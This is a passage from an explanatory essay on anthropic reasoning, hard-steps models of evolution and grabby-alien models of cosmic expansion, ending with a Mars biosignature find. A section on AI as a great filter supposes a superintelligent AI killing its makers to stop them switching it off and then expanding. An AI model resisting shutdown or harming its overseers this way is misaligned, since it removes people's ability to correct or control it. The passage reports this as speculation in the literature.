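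Whitmire's calculation has the same effect as SIA. If the number of habitable planets is fixed, making life a million times more likely on each planet also makes observers a million times more numerous. The calculation is therefore open to the main objection to SIA, known as the presumptuous philosopher. Imagine that physicists have two theories, one of which implies a universe with a billion times as many observers, and plan an experiment to find out which is true. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a billion times more probable. Most people think that nobody could learn this much about physics by reasoning alone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that SIA makes a vast or infinite universe almost certain before anyone looks at the cosmological evidence. It would also make it hard to dismiss the bizarre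 theory that every planet has countless copies on "other planes".

SSA has problems too. Its results depend on the reference class, the group from which you imagine having been drawn, and there is no agreed way to decide who belongs in it. If the inhabitants of the red dwarf planets are too unlike humans to belong, the odds in the table's last row go back to even.

SSA also leads to the doomsday argument. About 50 billion people have been born so far. If humanity settles the stars and grows to trillions of trillions of people, someone drawn at random from everyone who ever lives would almost certainly not be among the first 50 billion. Under SSA, your early place in human history is therefore evidence against such a future. Under SIA, this effect cancels out, because a future with more people also gives you more chances to exist.

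### Combining existence and selection

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a method they call full indexical conditioning, which avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem. A reasoner named Alice takes as evidence both that someone with exactly her memories exists and that she is the one selected from all observers. If there are M observers, the chance that one of them is Alice rises in proportion to M, but the chance of selecting her is 1/M. The two effects cancel, so a hypothesis gains no advantage just by implying a larger population.

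Brewer and colleagues compare this to running a computer simulation of a universe. If observers arise, the program picks one at random and prints that observer's memories. Otherwise, it reports that there were none. A printout of memories shows that at least one observer existed, and its details show something about what observers in that universe are typically like. In the two-universe example, this method gives the same odds as SSA.

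Applied to life in general, it gives a result close to Carter's. Suppose the universe has N suitable planets and each has a chance p of producing observers. Alice's existence then counts against a hypothesis in proportion to how likely it is that nobody would exist at all, so the evidence she has is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

This probability is close to 1 unless p is smaller than about 1/N. If there are 10²⁰ suitable planets, Alice can conclude only that p is probably not much below one in 10²⁰, and she would learn even less in a larger universe. Brewer and colleagues also work out what happens without the selection step, and they regard the result as absurd. If Alice starts by treating each power of ten for p as equally likely, she becomes 99.9 per cent certain that life begins on more than one in a thousand suitable planets, even if she has spent her whole life in a prison cell and never seen the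 sky.

They also address the problem of the reference class, arguing that the choice does not matter as long as the class is at least as wide as the question. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and has never learned the population of any country. If she starts by treating every split of people between Wales and the United States as equally likely, her own birth should raise her probability that Wales has more people from one half to three quarters. Wales actually has fewer people, but her reasoning would be sound, and one birth is only modest evidence.

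The same formula applies to stars. Humans live near a Sun-like star, even though red dwarfs are far more common. On the same starting assumption, this raises the probability that most observers live near Sun-like stars to three quarters. Brewer and colleagues conclude that red dwarfs probably do not host a large majority of life, but could host about as much as Sun-like stars do. The evidence concerns individuals, so it may mean only that civilisations near Sun-like stars have larger populations. It is also weak evidence about the future, because red dwarfs last so long that most of the life around them may not have begun yet. A probe could therefore reach a lifeless red dwarf system that would otherwise have produced its own inhabitants billions of years later.

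### Does life's early start show that it begins easily?

Life seems to have appeared within a few hundred million years of the first oceans, sooner than one might expect if abiogenesis were hard. But people took about four billion more years to evolve. If intelligence always takes that long, it can evolve only on planets where life began early, so any observers would find an early start in their own planet's history however hard abiogenesis is.

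Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how strongly life's early start on Earth favours easy abiogenesis, given that observers can exist only where life began early enough for intelligence to evolve. If abiogenesis is very rare, it is equally likely to have happened at any moment within that limit. The probability that it happened as early as it did on Earth is then the time life took to appear divided by the longest time it could have taken. If abiogenesis is easy, the probability is close to 1. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the strength of the evidence for easy abiogenesis.

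| Assumptions | Time life took to appear | Longest time it could have taken | Factor in favour of easy abiogenesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 10 million years | 3 billion years | 300 |
| Optimistic | 200 million years | 3 billion years | 15 |
| Conservative | 800 million years | 900 million years | 1.1 |

Statisticians often treat a factor above 10 as strong evidence. Only the hypothetical case is decisive, and Spiegel and Turner know of no direct evidence that life began so soon. They conclude that the answer depends mainly on the probabilities a person starts with.

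The astronomer David Kipping has since argued that the evidence is stronger. His paper *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) jointly estimated how quickly life begins and how long intelligence takes to evolve. Let T be Earth's habitable lifetime and t the time by which life had appeared. The odds that life begins quickly compared with T are then at least T/2t in the cases that matter here.

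Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, takes T as 5.3 billion years and applies the formula to successively earlier dates for life. Microfossils from 3.7 billion years ago give odds of 3.8 to 1. Carbon isotopes suggest that life existed 4.1 billion years ago, which raises the odds to 8.7 to 1. A recent genetic study dates the last common ancestor of everything now alive to 4.2 billion years ago, about 200 million years after the oceans formed. That date gives odds of 13 to 1, or about 10 to 1 to 18 to 1 given the uncertainty in the date.

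Kipping cautions that the new date may not survive scrutiny and that planets like the early Earth may themselves be rare. On these odds, someone who began with an even chance that abiogenesis is quick would now put it at 93 per cent. But within the remaining 7 per cent, the date does not help determine whether a planet's chance of producing life is one in a thousand or one in 10³⁰, because an early start is equally probable either way. Brewer and colleagues, using their own method, also conclude that early life is weak evidence for high rates of abiogenesis and leaves very low rates possible.

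Even if life arises quickly, intelligence may be rare. In 2020, Kipping inferred that if Earth's history ran again, life would probably reappear, but intelligence might not.

### Hard steps

Carter argued separately that civilisations like ours are extremely rare. Evolution took about four billion years to produce a civilisation on Earth, and the Sun will shine for about ten billion in all. These durations are similar, although one depends on biology and the other on nuclear physics and gravity. It would be a coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it typically took much less time, humans should have appeared much earlier. If it typically takes much more, most stars die before intelligence evolves, and on the few planets where it does evolve, it usually appears late in the star's life. Carter favoured this last possibility because it fits what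 we see.

Carter supposed that evolution must pass through several hard steps. A hard step is a stage so unlikely that its expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable life. The origin of life may be one, and the first complex cells another.

If a single hard step has an average waiting time a, and a planet stays habitable for a much shorter time T, the chance that the step happens in time is about T/a. If it does happen, it is equally likely to do so at any moment in T.

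Now suppose there are two steps and the second can only follow the first. The chance that both fall within T would be (T/a₁) × (T/a₂) if the order did not matter. Only half of the possible pairs of dates are in the right order, so the chance is T²/2a₁a₂. For n steps, the chance is approximately:

Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

If a civilisation requires n hard steps, the chance that a planet produces one rises as the nth power of the time the planet stays habitable. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation.

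On planets where all n steps happen, the dates of the steps are like points placed at random on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, including the time left after the last step, and each gap has an average length of T/(n + 1). This is true even if one step is a million times harder than another, because making a step harder reduces the number of planets that succeed but hardly changes when the step happens on those that do.

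*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that the model it applies to the history of life has been used in cancer research since 1953. A cell usually needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, each of which would take far longer than a human lifetime to appear in any given cell. The predicted rise in cancer risk with age matches what doctors observe. The model therefore works for at least one biological process, but this does not show that it works for the history of life.

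Hanson and colleagues use the spacing rule to estimate how many hard steps there were on Earth. They take the planet's habitable lifetime as 5.4 billion years and look at two gaps:

- Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years. Dividing 5.4 by 1.1 gives 4.9 gaps, which means 3.9 steps.
- Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear. Dividing 5.4 by 0.4 gives 13.5 gaps, which means 12.5 steps.

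The estimates differ by a factor of three, which is unsurprising because each comes from a single gap whose length depends partly on luck. The date of the first life is also uncertain. If life took between 0.2 and 0.8 billion years to appear, the number of steps could be anywhere from 26 down to 5.7. Hanson and colleagues settle on a middle estimate of at least six.

The estimated number of hard steps depends just as much on forecasts of how long Earth will stay habitable. In 1983 Carter assumed that Earth's habitable period was about half over, and so found only one or two hard steps. Later climate models shortened the remaining time to about a billion years, which raised the estimate. Kipping cites a newer forecast of 1.8 billion years, and using that figure in Hanson and colleagues' calculation lowers the estimate again, to 2.4 steps.

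If there were many hard steps, life's early start is also weaker evidence that abiogenesis is easy than it seemed. Six hard steps would divide 5.4 billion years into seven gaps averaging about 0.8 billion years, so life should appear fairly early even if abiogenesis is one of the hard steps. Kipping's odds of 13 to 1 come from a calculation with only two stages, the origin of life and the evolution of intelligence. The same kind of calculation with six hard steps gives about 5 to 1.

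### How rare would civilisations be?

Counting hard steps does not show how hard they are. Suppose there are six, and each has an average waiting time ten times as long as a planet's habitable life. About one habitable planet in 700 million would produce a civilisation, so a galaxy with 100 billion such planets would produce more than a hundred over its history. If each waiting time were a hundred times as long as the habitable life, there would be one civilisation in about 7,000 galaxies. The dates of the steps on a successful planet would look the same in both cases.

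Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate the waiting times from the fossil record. They considered up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They began by treating every power of ten as equally likely for each waiting time, up to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then updated on the dates of the transitions, allowing for the fact that nobody could have observed a history in which one came too late.

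Very short typical waiting times fit the dates badly, because a step that usually takes ten million years should not have taken a billion. Very long ones are not ruled out in the same way, because observers exist only on the few planets where the wait happened to be short. The table gives the probability that a planet like Earth has better than a one in 10²⁴ chance of producing intelligence. If the chance is lower than that, humanity is almost certainly alone in the observable universe.

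| Transitions included | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 94% | 68% |
| Life, complex cells and intelligence | 84% | 30% |
| Life, complex cells, sex and intelligence | 71% | 11% |

The result depends on the dates of the transitions, the number included, and the upper limit on waiting times, which is a guess of 10¹⁰ billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that, with three transitions, this limit would have to fall to about 40 billion years to give even a 10 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has a better than one in ten chance of producing intelligence. They consider such a low limit unrealistic, given how little anyone knows about these transitions. They also acknowledge that adopting SIA would overturn their result, because SIA rules out very slow rates.

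A red dwarf can last a trillion years, about 200 times as long as Earth stays habitable. Under the hard-steps model, with only two hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for all that time would be 200², or 40,000, times as likely as Earth to produce a civilisation. Humans do not live near a red dwarf, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes these planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. Astronomers may be able to test this prediction. It is a much stronger claim than Brewer and colleagues make from the same observation, because it also relies on the hard-steps model. If red dwarf planets are in fact as suitable as Earth, most civilisations may arise in the future, and it would be puzzling that humanity appeared so early.

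### Were the steps hard at all?

The hard-steps model assumes that the chance of each transition stays the same from year to year. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) criticises Carter for assuming steady environmental conditions and a planet closed off from its surroundings. It also argues that Carter reasoned from ignorance about how evolution works, so his conclusion should be open to revision as biologists and astronomers learn more.

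In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative with no hard steps. They argue that Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans, and perhaps for some of their evolutionary ancestors, so each stage could evolve only after the environment changed. For example, the air has had enough oxygen to support humans for only about the last 800 million years. On this view, intelligence evolved late because the conditions it needed took a long time to develop, and it may have been fairly likely once they existed.

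Defenders of hard steps point to transitions that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells. Multicellular life evolved independently more than 40 times, so it cannot have been very hard. But Mills and colleagues argue that a transition could be unique without being improbable. For instance, the first organisms to make it might have taken the space and food that a second attempt would have needed, or earlier attempts might have died out without leaving fossils.

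Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They changed their model so that the last two transitions were impossible until the environment allowed them. This made short waiting times more likely, but they still found a probability of over 60 per cent that a planet's chance of producing intelligence was below one in 10¹². That figure partly reflects the wide range they started with. They also argue, more convincingly, that anyone who blames the delay on the environment has to explain why the environment took so long to change, and why it did so only shortly before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If geological change happened to take about as long as the Sun's lifetime, that would be as much of a coincidence as evolution taking that long, unless the Sun somehow sets the pace of geological change.

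The dispute matters for expansion because it affects how likely we should think planets with microbes are to produce civilisations. If there were several hard steps, most of these planets will never produce anyone who could use their resources or object to losing them. If Mills and colleagues are right, planets that go through the same changes as Earth will produce civilisations fairly reliably, and a planet that has only microbes today may just be at an earlier stage. To settle the question, biologists would need evidence that complex cells or human-like intelligence had evolved more than once, because finding a second, independent origin of life would not be enough.

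## Models of civilisations that expand through space

The number of hard steps affects both how common civilisations are and when they appear. If there were several, we should expect most civilisations to arise long after ours, on planets that stay habitable much longer than Earth. Hanson and colleagues explain why humans are here so early by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising. They use this idea to estimate how common such civilisations are, how fast they spread, and when we might meet one.

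### Why humans look early

About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times as long. If a civilisation requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce one. If the planets of small, long-lived stars are suitable, nearly all civilisations should arise around those stars, and most should arise trillions of years from now. Humans appeared much earlier, when the universe was 13.8 billion years old.

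To estimate how early humanity arose, Hanson and colleagues calculated when civilisations would appear if none ever stopped another from arising. They allowed for changes in the rate of star formation and for nearby stellar explosions, which made much of the early universe unsafe for complex life.

| Hard steps | Longest time any planet stays habitable | Share of civilisations that arise before today |
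|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 billion years | Under 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 billion years | Under 10% |
| 2 | 20 billion years | Under 12.4% |
| 2 or more | Over a trillion years | Under 1% |

### A deadline for new civilisations

Suppose instead that some early civilisations spread and take over the planets around them, which prevents new civilisations from evolving there. Once the universe is full, no new civilisations can evolve anywhere. It is then no longer surprising that humanity appeared so early, because any civilisation that evolves on an untouched planet must do so before the universe fills up.

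Hanson and colleagues call the civilisations that set the deadline "grabby". Four assumptions define them:

1. They spread in every direction at a constant speed, which is the same for all of them.
2. They clearly change the appearance of the space they hold.
3. The chance that one has arisen in a given region grows as a power of the time since the Big Bang, but no more can arise there once another has taken the region.
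4. They last until another expanding civilisation displaces them.

The case for the first two assumptions comes from Earth's history. Species and cultures have tended to move into unoccupied territory when it had resources they could use, and using those resources usually changed how the territory looked. Even if most civilisations never did this in space, the few that did would affect the universe far more than all the others.

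The model has three parameters: a power, a timescale and a speed. The power determines how steeply the birth rate rises. It is based on the number of hard steps in Earth's history but need not equal that number, because a galaxy has planets of many ages and some hard steps may have happened before Earth formed or may still be ahead of us. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

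The timescale determines how common expanding civilisations are. To estimate it, Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of becoming an expanding civilisation within about ten million years, which is almost immediate on a cosmic scale. They then treat today's date as a random draw from the dates on which such civilisations begin. This doesn't require humanity ever to expand. They compare it to judging, from the way things fall on an unfamiliar planet, that you could jump 1.3 metres there. You could conclude that the gravity is weak even if you never jumped.

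They then simulate the result by scattering 100 million possible origins at random places, with dates drawn from the power law. Starting with the earliest, the simulation deletes every origin that an existing civilisation would already have reached. The origins that remain are the expanding civilisations. Changing the speed or the timescale only stretches or shrinks this pattern, so one set of simulations for each power covers every speed and timescale.

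### Why fast expansion is hard to see coming

The estimate of the third parameter, speed, comes from the fact that nobody has seen an expanding civilisation. Light from one always arrives before its probes do, but if the probes are fast, the gap is short. If a civilisation starts spreading a billion light years away, its light reaches Earth after a billion years, ignoring the expansion of space. At half the speed of light, its probes arrive a billion years after the light. At 90 per cent of light speed they arrive about 110 million years after it, and at 99 per cent only ten million.

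A civilisation whose probes spread at half the speed of light has filled a sphere with half the radius, and so one eighth of the volume, of the sphere its light has filled. One eighth of all the civilisations whose light could have reached Earth by now would therefore have reached it with probes too. At 90 per cent of light speed the share is 73 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 97 per cent. Humans could not have evolved on a planet that settlers had already taken. If expansion is fast, people who do evolve on an unsettled planet will therefore usually see no other civilisations, because most civilisations near enough to see would already have arrived.

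In the simulations, expanding civilisations hold a third to a half of the universe at the average date on which a new one begins. If they spread slowly, many of their territories would be visible from Earth, and most would look far larger than the full Moon. No such territory has been seen, so Hanson and colleagues infer that expanding civilisations travel at more than half the speed of light, and speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the observations poorly.

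Even an expansion speed of half the speed of light is a poor fit. In one of the paper's two worked scenarios, which uses that speed and a power of 6, more than three quarters of new expanding civilisations can already see another one when they begin.

### What the fitted model implies

After fitting all three parameters, Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they could meet another civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years. If they stay at home, the wait would be about twice as long, since only one side would be travelling.

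The two worked scenarios show how much the dates depend on the parameters. The ranges cover the middle half of the simulated civilisations.

| | Half light speed, power 6 | Three quarters of light speed, power 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the universe when they begin | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years |
| Time from beginning to first meeting | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |

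The galaxy counts are easy to misread because most galaxies are small. Hanson and colleagues take the average galaxy to have about 100 million stars, a thousandth as many as the Milky Way. A territory of 100,000 average galaxies has about as many stars as 100 Milky Ways, roughly the number Bostrom assumed for the Virgo Supercluster. The largest territories would have 300 times as many.

If expanding civilisations develop from quiet ones, the model also implies that the more often quiet civilisations go on to expand, the fewer quiet ones there can have been. Otherwise, expanding civilisations would already have filled the universe. Hanson and colleagues calculate how many quiet civilisations there must be for each expanding one before we should expect another quiet one near us. They assume a power of 6, expansion at close to light speed, and quiet civilisations that last a million years.

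| To expect one other quiet civilisation | Quiet civilisations needed per expanding one |
|---|---|
| Active anywhere that light could have reached us from | Over 1,000 |
| In the Milky Way at any time so far | Over 10,000 |
| Active in the Milky Way now | Over 10 million |

If civilisations expand at half the speed of light, these thresholds are four to eight times lower. If one quiet civilisation in a hundred later expands, the expected number of others in the Milky Way's whole history is about 0.01. People who hope that humanity will spread through space, and who think its chances are typical, should therefore expect to find nobody else in the galaxy.

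In the blog post *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson points out that if the Milky Way has never had another civilisation, 10,000 is roughly the highest the ratio could be, and humanity's chance of expanding could be much better than one in 10,000. He was replying to the astronomer Avi Loeb, who had misread the figure as a prediction that the chance is less than one in 10,000.

A galaxy can therefore be empty even if the universe is populated. If one expanding civilisation begins per million galaxies, the other 999,999 have none until settlers arrive. The model gives no estimate of how many planets have microbes or animals, and it assumes nothing about what expanding civilisations value, whether they can feel, or whether they fight or keep peaceful borders when they meet. It does not show that such civilisations exist, only what they would be like if they explain why humanity appeared so early.

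### Earlier models without hard steps

Hanson and colleagues based their model on work by the physicist S. Jay Olson, who did not use hard steps. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), Olson assumed that civilisations appear in proportion to the number of Earth-like planets that are between 4.5 and 6 billion years old and have had no recent gamma-ray burst nearby. On this assumption, humans are only slightly early even if no civilisation ever expands. The earliness puzzle therefore depends on assuming hard steps and long-lived planets.

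Olson instead considered several possibilities for how typical our date is, and calculated how much of the sky alien territory should cover in each.

| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Humanity arrived at the average date | Rate that best fits our date | Humanity arrived unusually late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 39% | 98% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 3% | 21% |
| 90% | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.5% |

In the scenarios where Earth should be able to see any territory, the nearest would typically be about a billion light years away and cover around 1 per cent of the sky. Olson also noted that civilisations with better technology would probably change their galaxies more, which would make them easier to recognise, but they would also spread faster, so fewer of them would be visible before they arrived.

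### What an empty sky suggests about our own future

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, used the same kind of model to ask how likely a civilisation like ours is to begin expanding and how fast it could expand. They reasoned with SIA, which favours hypotheses that imply more observers in our situation, in this case people on an untouched planet 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

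SIA favours the hypotheses that expansion is rare and that it is slow, because either would leave more of the universe untouched and allow more civilisations like ours to exist. Let q be the fraction of civilisations like ours that go on to expand, and let v be their speed as a fraction of light speed. If nobody knows even roughly how often civilisations arise, SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by q, and of each value of v by v³.

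SIA strongly favours slower expansion. If two equally convincing lectures put the practical speed limit at 10 per cent and 90 per cent of light speed, you would consider each equally likely before applying SIA. Afterwards the odds would be 729 to 1 for the slower speed.

SIA favours slow expansion partly because slow expansion allows many civilisations. Many slow expanders should be easy to see, so if astronomers search the sky and find none, slow expansion becomes less likely again. Olson and Ord's formula divides the prior probability of each speed v by v³ + f(1 − v³), where f is the share of visible expanding civilisations that the search would have noticed. Applied to the two lectures, the formula gives these results.

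| Share the search would have noticed | Probability of the slower speed if it finds none |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

Olson and Ord do not estimate what share of civilisations existing observations would have detected. Hanson and colleagues in effect assume that the share is 100 per cent, and they conclude that expansion is fast. Under the same assumption, Olson and Ord's formula would only return their original opinion about speed. The results differ because Hanson and colleagues use the current age of the universe to fix the number of civilisations, so an empty sky can only mean that the civilisations are fast. Olson and Ord allow the number to be almost anything, so an empty sky might just mean that there are few.

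Searching for alien civilisations does not change the pessimistic result for q. Finding no expanding civilisations limits how many there can be, and that number is the number of civilisations like ours multiplied by q. Many civilisations with a small q therefore fit the observation as well as a few with a large q, and SIA gives more weight to the case with many. If q is initially equally likely to be one in ten or one in a thousand, SIA makes the smaller value 100 times as likely as the larger, and the search leaves that ratio unchanged.

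A low q could mean that most civilisations choose not to expand. But if a civilisation must first survive and then choose to expand, and the two chances are independent, the same reasoning lowers the estimates of both. Someone who accepts the model and SIA should therefore think human extinction more likely than before. The adjustment would disappear only if humanity began to expand.

Olson and Ord suggest testing SIA and the model by seeing how fast spacecraft can travel in practice. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to a nearby star, aims for 20 per cent of light speed. If SIA is sound, engineers should meet unexpected difficulties and find that the practical limit is low. If much higher speeds turn out to be practical, something is wrong with SIA or with the model, and the pessimistic result about survival loses its support. Anyone who already rejects SIA because of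 the objections given earlier, such as the presumptuous philosopher objection, doesn't need this test to reject that result.

### Is our date a typical one?

Hanson and colleagues must assume that today's date is representative of the dates on which expanding civilisations begin. This applies SSA to civilisations, which raises the question of which ones belong in the reference class. If most civilisations arise around red dwarfs, we may learn little about their dates from ours. Brewer and colleagues find that the date at which an observer near a Sun-like star exists is at most weak evidence about when life appears around red dwarfs, and only if life develops in similar ways around both kinds of star.

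Hanson and colleagues had found that SSA implies expanding civilisations in our future. The independent researcher Tristan Cook rebuilt the model and reported that SSA does not imply this. Hanson disputes Cook's result in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*.

The hard steps are also in doubt. Mills and colleagues propose that each stage of evolution instead had to wait for Earth's environment to change. If they are right, the main reason for expecting most civilisations to come later disappears. But they say they have not disproved hard steps, and some of their evidence fits the older model. They list five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. These came about 840 million years apart on average, and the longest gaps were only two to three times the shortest, which is roughly the spacing that hard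 steps would produce.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, avoids the dispute with a model that has no hard steps. Each galaxy has the same small chance per billion years of launching a wave of self-spreading machines, or anything else that makes the places it reaches unable to produce observers. The waves need not be visible. If λ is the launch rate per galaxy, the fraction of the universe they have filled by now is:

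1 − e^(−kλ)

The constant k depends on the speed of the expansion waves and the earliest possible launch date. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, waves at a tenth of light speed would have filled half the universe by today even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched one. At close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough. A more cautious starting date adds Earth's age to the date when the oldest known rocky planets formed, which gives 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. With that start, waves at a tenth of light speed would have filled half the universe if one galaxy in 240,000 had launched one.

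Ten times as many launches as would fill half the universe would fill 99.9 per cent of it. So either launches are extraordinarily rare, or humanity lives in one of the last unfilled regions. Kipping shows that which of these to favour depends on how one reasons from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), existing in an untouched region is no evidence either way, since anyone in our position would be in such a region. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours an intermediate case. If launches and civilisations become more common together, the number of observers is largest when expansion waves have filled about 63 per cent of the universe.

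That is close to Hanson and colleagues' 40 to 50 per cent, but it comes from a rough argument that applies only to the present date. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) adds that if the universe were mostly filled, our region would be one of the few empty ones, which conflicts with the usual assumption in cosmology that every large region looks much like every other.

### Can small stars have civilisations?

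The most direct way to remove the earliness puzzle is to deny that small stars can have civilisations. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) argues that planets around red dwarfs can support observers for only a small part of the star's life, which would explain both why we appeared so early and why we orbit a Sun-like star. One possible reason is that the planet's geological activity stops. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes civilisations can arise only in the way ours did. Many planets seem to have deep global oceans, where most of the suggested problems with red dwarfs, such as the early loss of an atmosphere, would matter less. They also calculate that almost all small stars would have to be unsuitable for civilisations to remove the puzzle.

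If almost all small stars are unsuitable for advanced life, humanity's early arrival is not very puzzling. With six hard steps and no planet habitable for more than ten billion years, humanity would be among roughly the first tenth of civilisations. A one in ten chance hardly needs to be explained by supposing that aliens fill half the universe. The case for a deadline therefore depends mostly on whether small stars are suitable, which nobody knows.

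Kipping has proposed that small stars are unsuitable and that civilisations like ours are common on planets like Earth but almost never expand. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson answers that the observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars, so for Kipping to be right the chance of expanding would have to be absurdly small, even though interstellar travel looks feasible and the pressures towards it are strong. Kipping's 2026 figures support his claim about small stars but do not show that civilisations like ours are common. If they are rare, the chance of expanding need not be small.

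### One speed and visible changes

In the models of Olson and of Hanson and colleagues, all expanding civilisations spread at the same speed. Olson argues that advanced civilisations should end up with similar technology because they face the same physical limits. Competition would also favour the fastest. If some were slower, we could see their territories for longer before they reached us, so the fact that we see none is evidence against even a minority of slow expanders.

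Loeb argues that travelling near light speed would take unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations suggest that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could supply the energy, though dust is a more serious problem. Kipping has complained that near-light speed makes the theory impossible to test, since no one could see such civilisations coming. Hanson replies that engineers will learn the maximum speed of probes long before anyone meets an alien.

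The assumption that aliens visibly change the territory they occupy is weaker. Hanson and colleagues concede that the territory might look only subtly different, in which case astronomers could search for faint circular borders in the sky. Their estimate of expansion speed would then fail, because it relies on the fact that we have looked and seen nothing. The rest of the model would still hold as long as people could tell if they were living inside such a territory.

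*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) argues that AI-directed expansion would probably be hard for others to notice. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could supply in a few hours. A civilisation that launched one such probe a year could visit all of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years in 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

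Expansion of this kind would not dim stars or alter galaxies. It might not stop new civilisations from evolving either, in which case there would be no deadline. Ivliev nevertheless thinks that an old civilisation in our part of the galaxy would have left machines in or near the Solar System, and takes the fact that we know of none as evidence that no such civilisation existed. This is weaker evidence than an unaltered sky, because a small, inactive probe would be much easier to miss than a rebuilt galaxy.

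### Does AI stop civilisations before they spread?

None of these models explains why a civilisation might fail to expand. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astrophysicist Michael Garrett proposes that AI is the reason. He argues that AI can advance faster than space settlement because it is mainly a computing problem, whereas settling another planet requires energy, new materials and ways to keep people alive. A civilisation would therefore probably develop superintelligent AI while it still lived on one planet, where a single disaster could destroy it. Garrett suggests that civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years after they become detectable.

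Garrett puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. With optimistic values for the other factors, the galaxy produces about 0.01 civilisations a year, so only one or two exist at any time, and it is unsurprising that we have detected no radio signals. But he mentions that biologists often prefer values many orders of magnitude lower for how often life and intelligence arise. With those values, the galaxy would be silent even if civilisations lasted a very long time, so the silence is not evidence that AI destroys them.

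The absence of settlers is harder for this theory to explain, because AI would have to stop civilisations with almost perfect reliability. At a rate of 0.01 new civilisations a year, the galaxy would have produced about 100 million in ten billion years, and any one that escaped could have settled the whole galaxy. If other galaxies were similar, then by Kipping's figures for slow waves, half the universe would be full by now if one civilisation in 100 trillion had launched such a wave.

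If AI destroys its makers, this can explain the absence of aliens only if the AI also fails to expand through space. A superintelligent AI could expand more easily than its makers because it would need no life support. Garrett acknowledges that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* makes this the main objection to blaming AI for the absence of aliens. Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest that AI might have no drive to expand, since it need not be a product of evolution. The paper replies that an AI aggressive enough to destroy its creators is unlikely to have no interest in expanding.

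This is not conclusive, because an AI might kill its makers only to stop them switching it off, and then have no use for other stars. But that would explain the missing machines only if every such AI were like that, and other explanations have the same difficulty. According to Ivliev, the astronomer Sergey Popov has argued that rational AI advisers would talk civilisations out of expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev answers that an AI could have better reasons to expand, such as keeping copies of a civilisation's knowledge and living things where no single disaster could destroy them all.

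In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes that civilisations die out because their populations shrink, and that their machines, being only tools, then stop working. Dougan infers from the lack of any visible sign of alien civilisations that machines never become conscious. But a machine does not need to be conscious to copy itself, just as plants reproduce without consciousness. A self-replicating probe launched before its makers died out could keep spreading without them.

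The objection does not apply to another disaster Garrett describes, which comes before superintelligence. In it, rival powers give AI control over weapons, and its fast decisions escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Such a war could destroy the machines along with their makers, leaving nothing to expand into space.

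## What searches for life and technology have ruled out

All of these explanations start from the fact that nobody has found life or technology beyond Earth. Scientists search for observable signs of life, called biosignatures, and of technology, called technosignatures. A failed search is good evidence against something only if the search would probably have found it if it were there, so the strength of the evidence depends on where people have looked and what they could have detected.

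### A spotted rock on Mars

In July 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover found a mudstone that scientists named Cheyava Falls in a dry river channel that once fed a lake in Jezero crater. The rock contains organic carbon and has millimetre-sized "leopard spots". Hurowitz and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the spots contain iron minerals, probably vivianite and greigite. Microbes in mud on Earth often produce both minerals when they get energy from reactions between organic matter, iron and sulphate.

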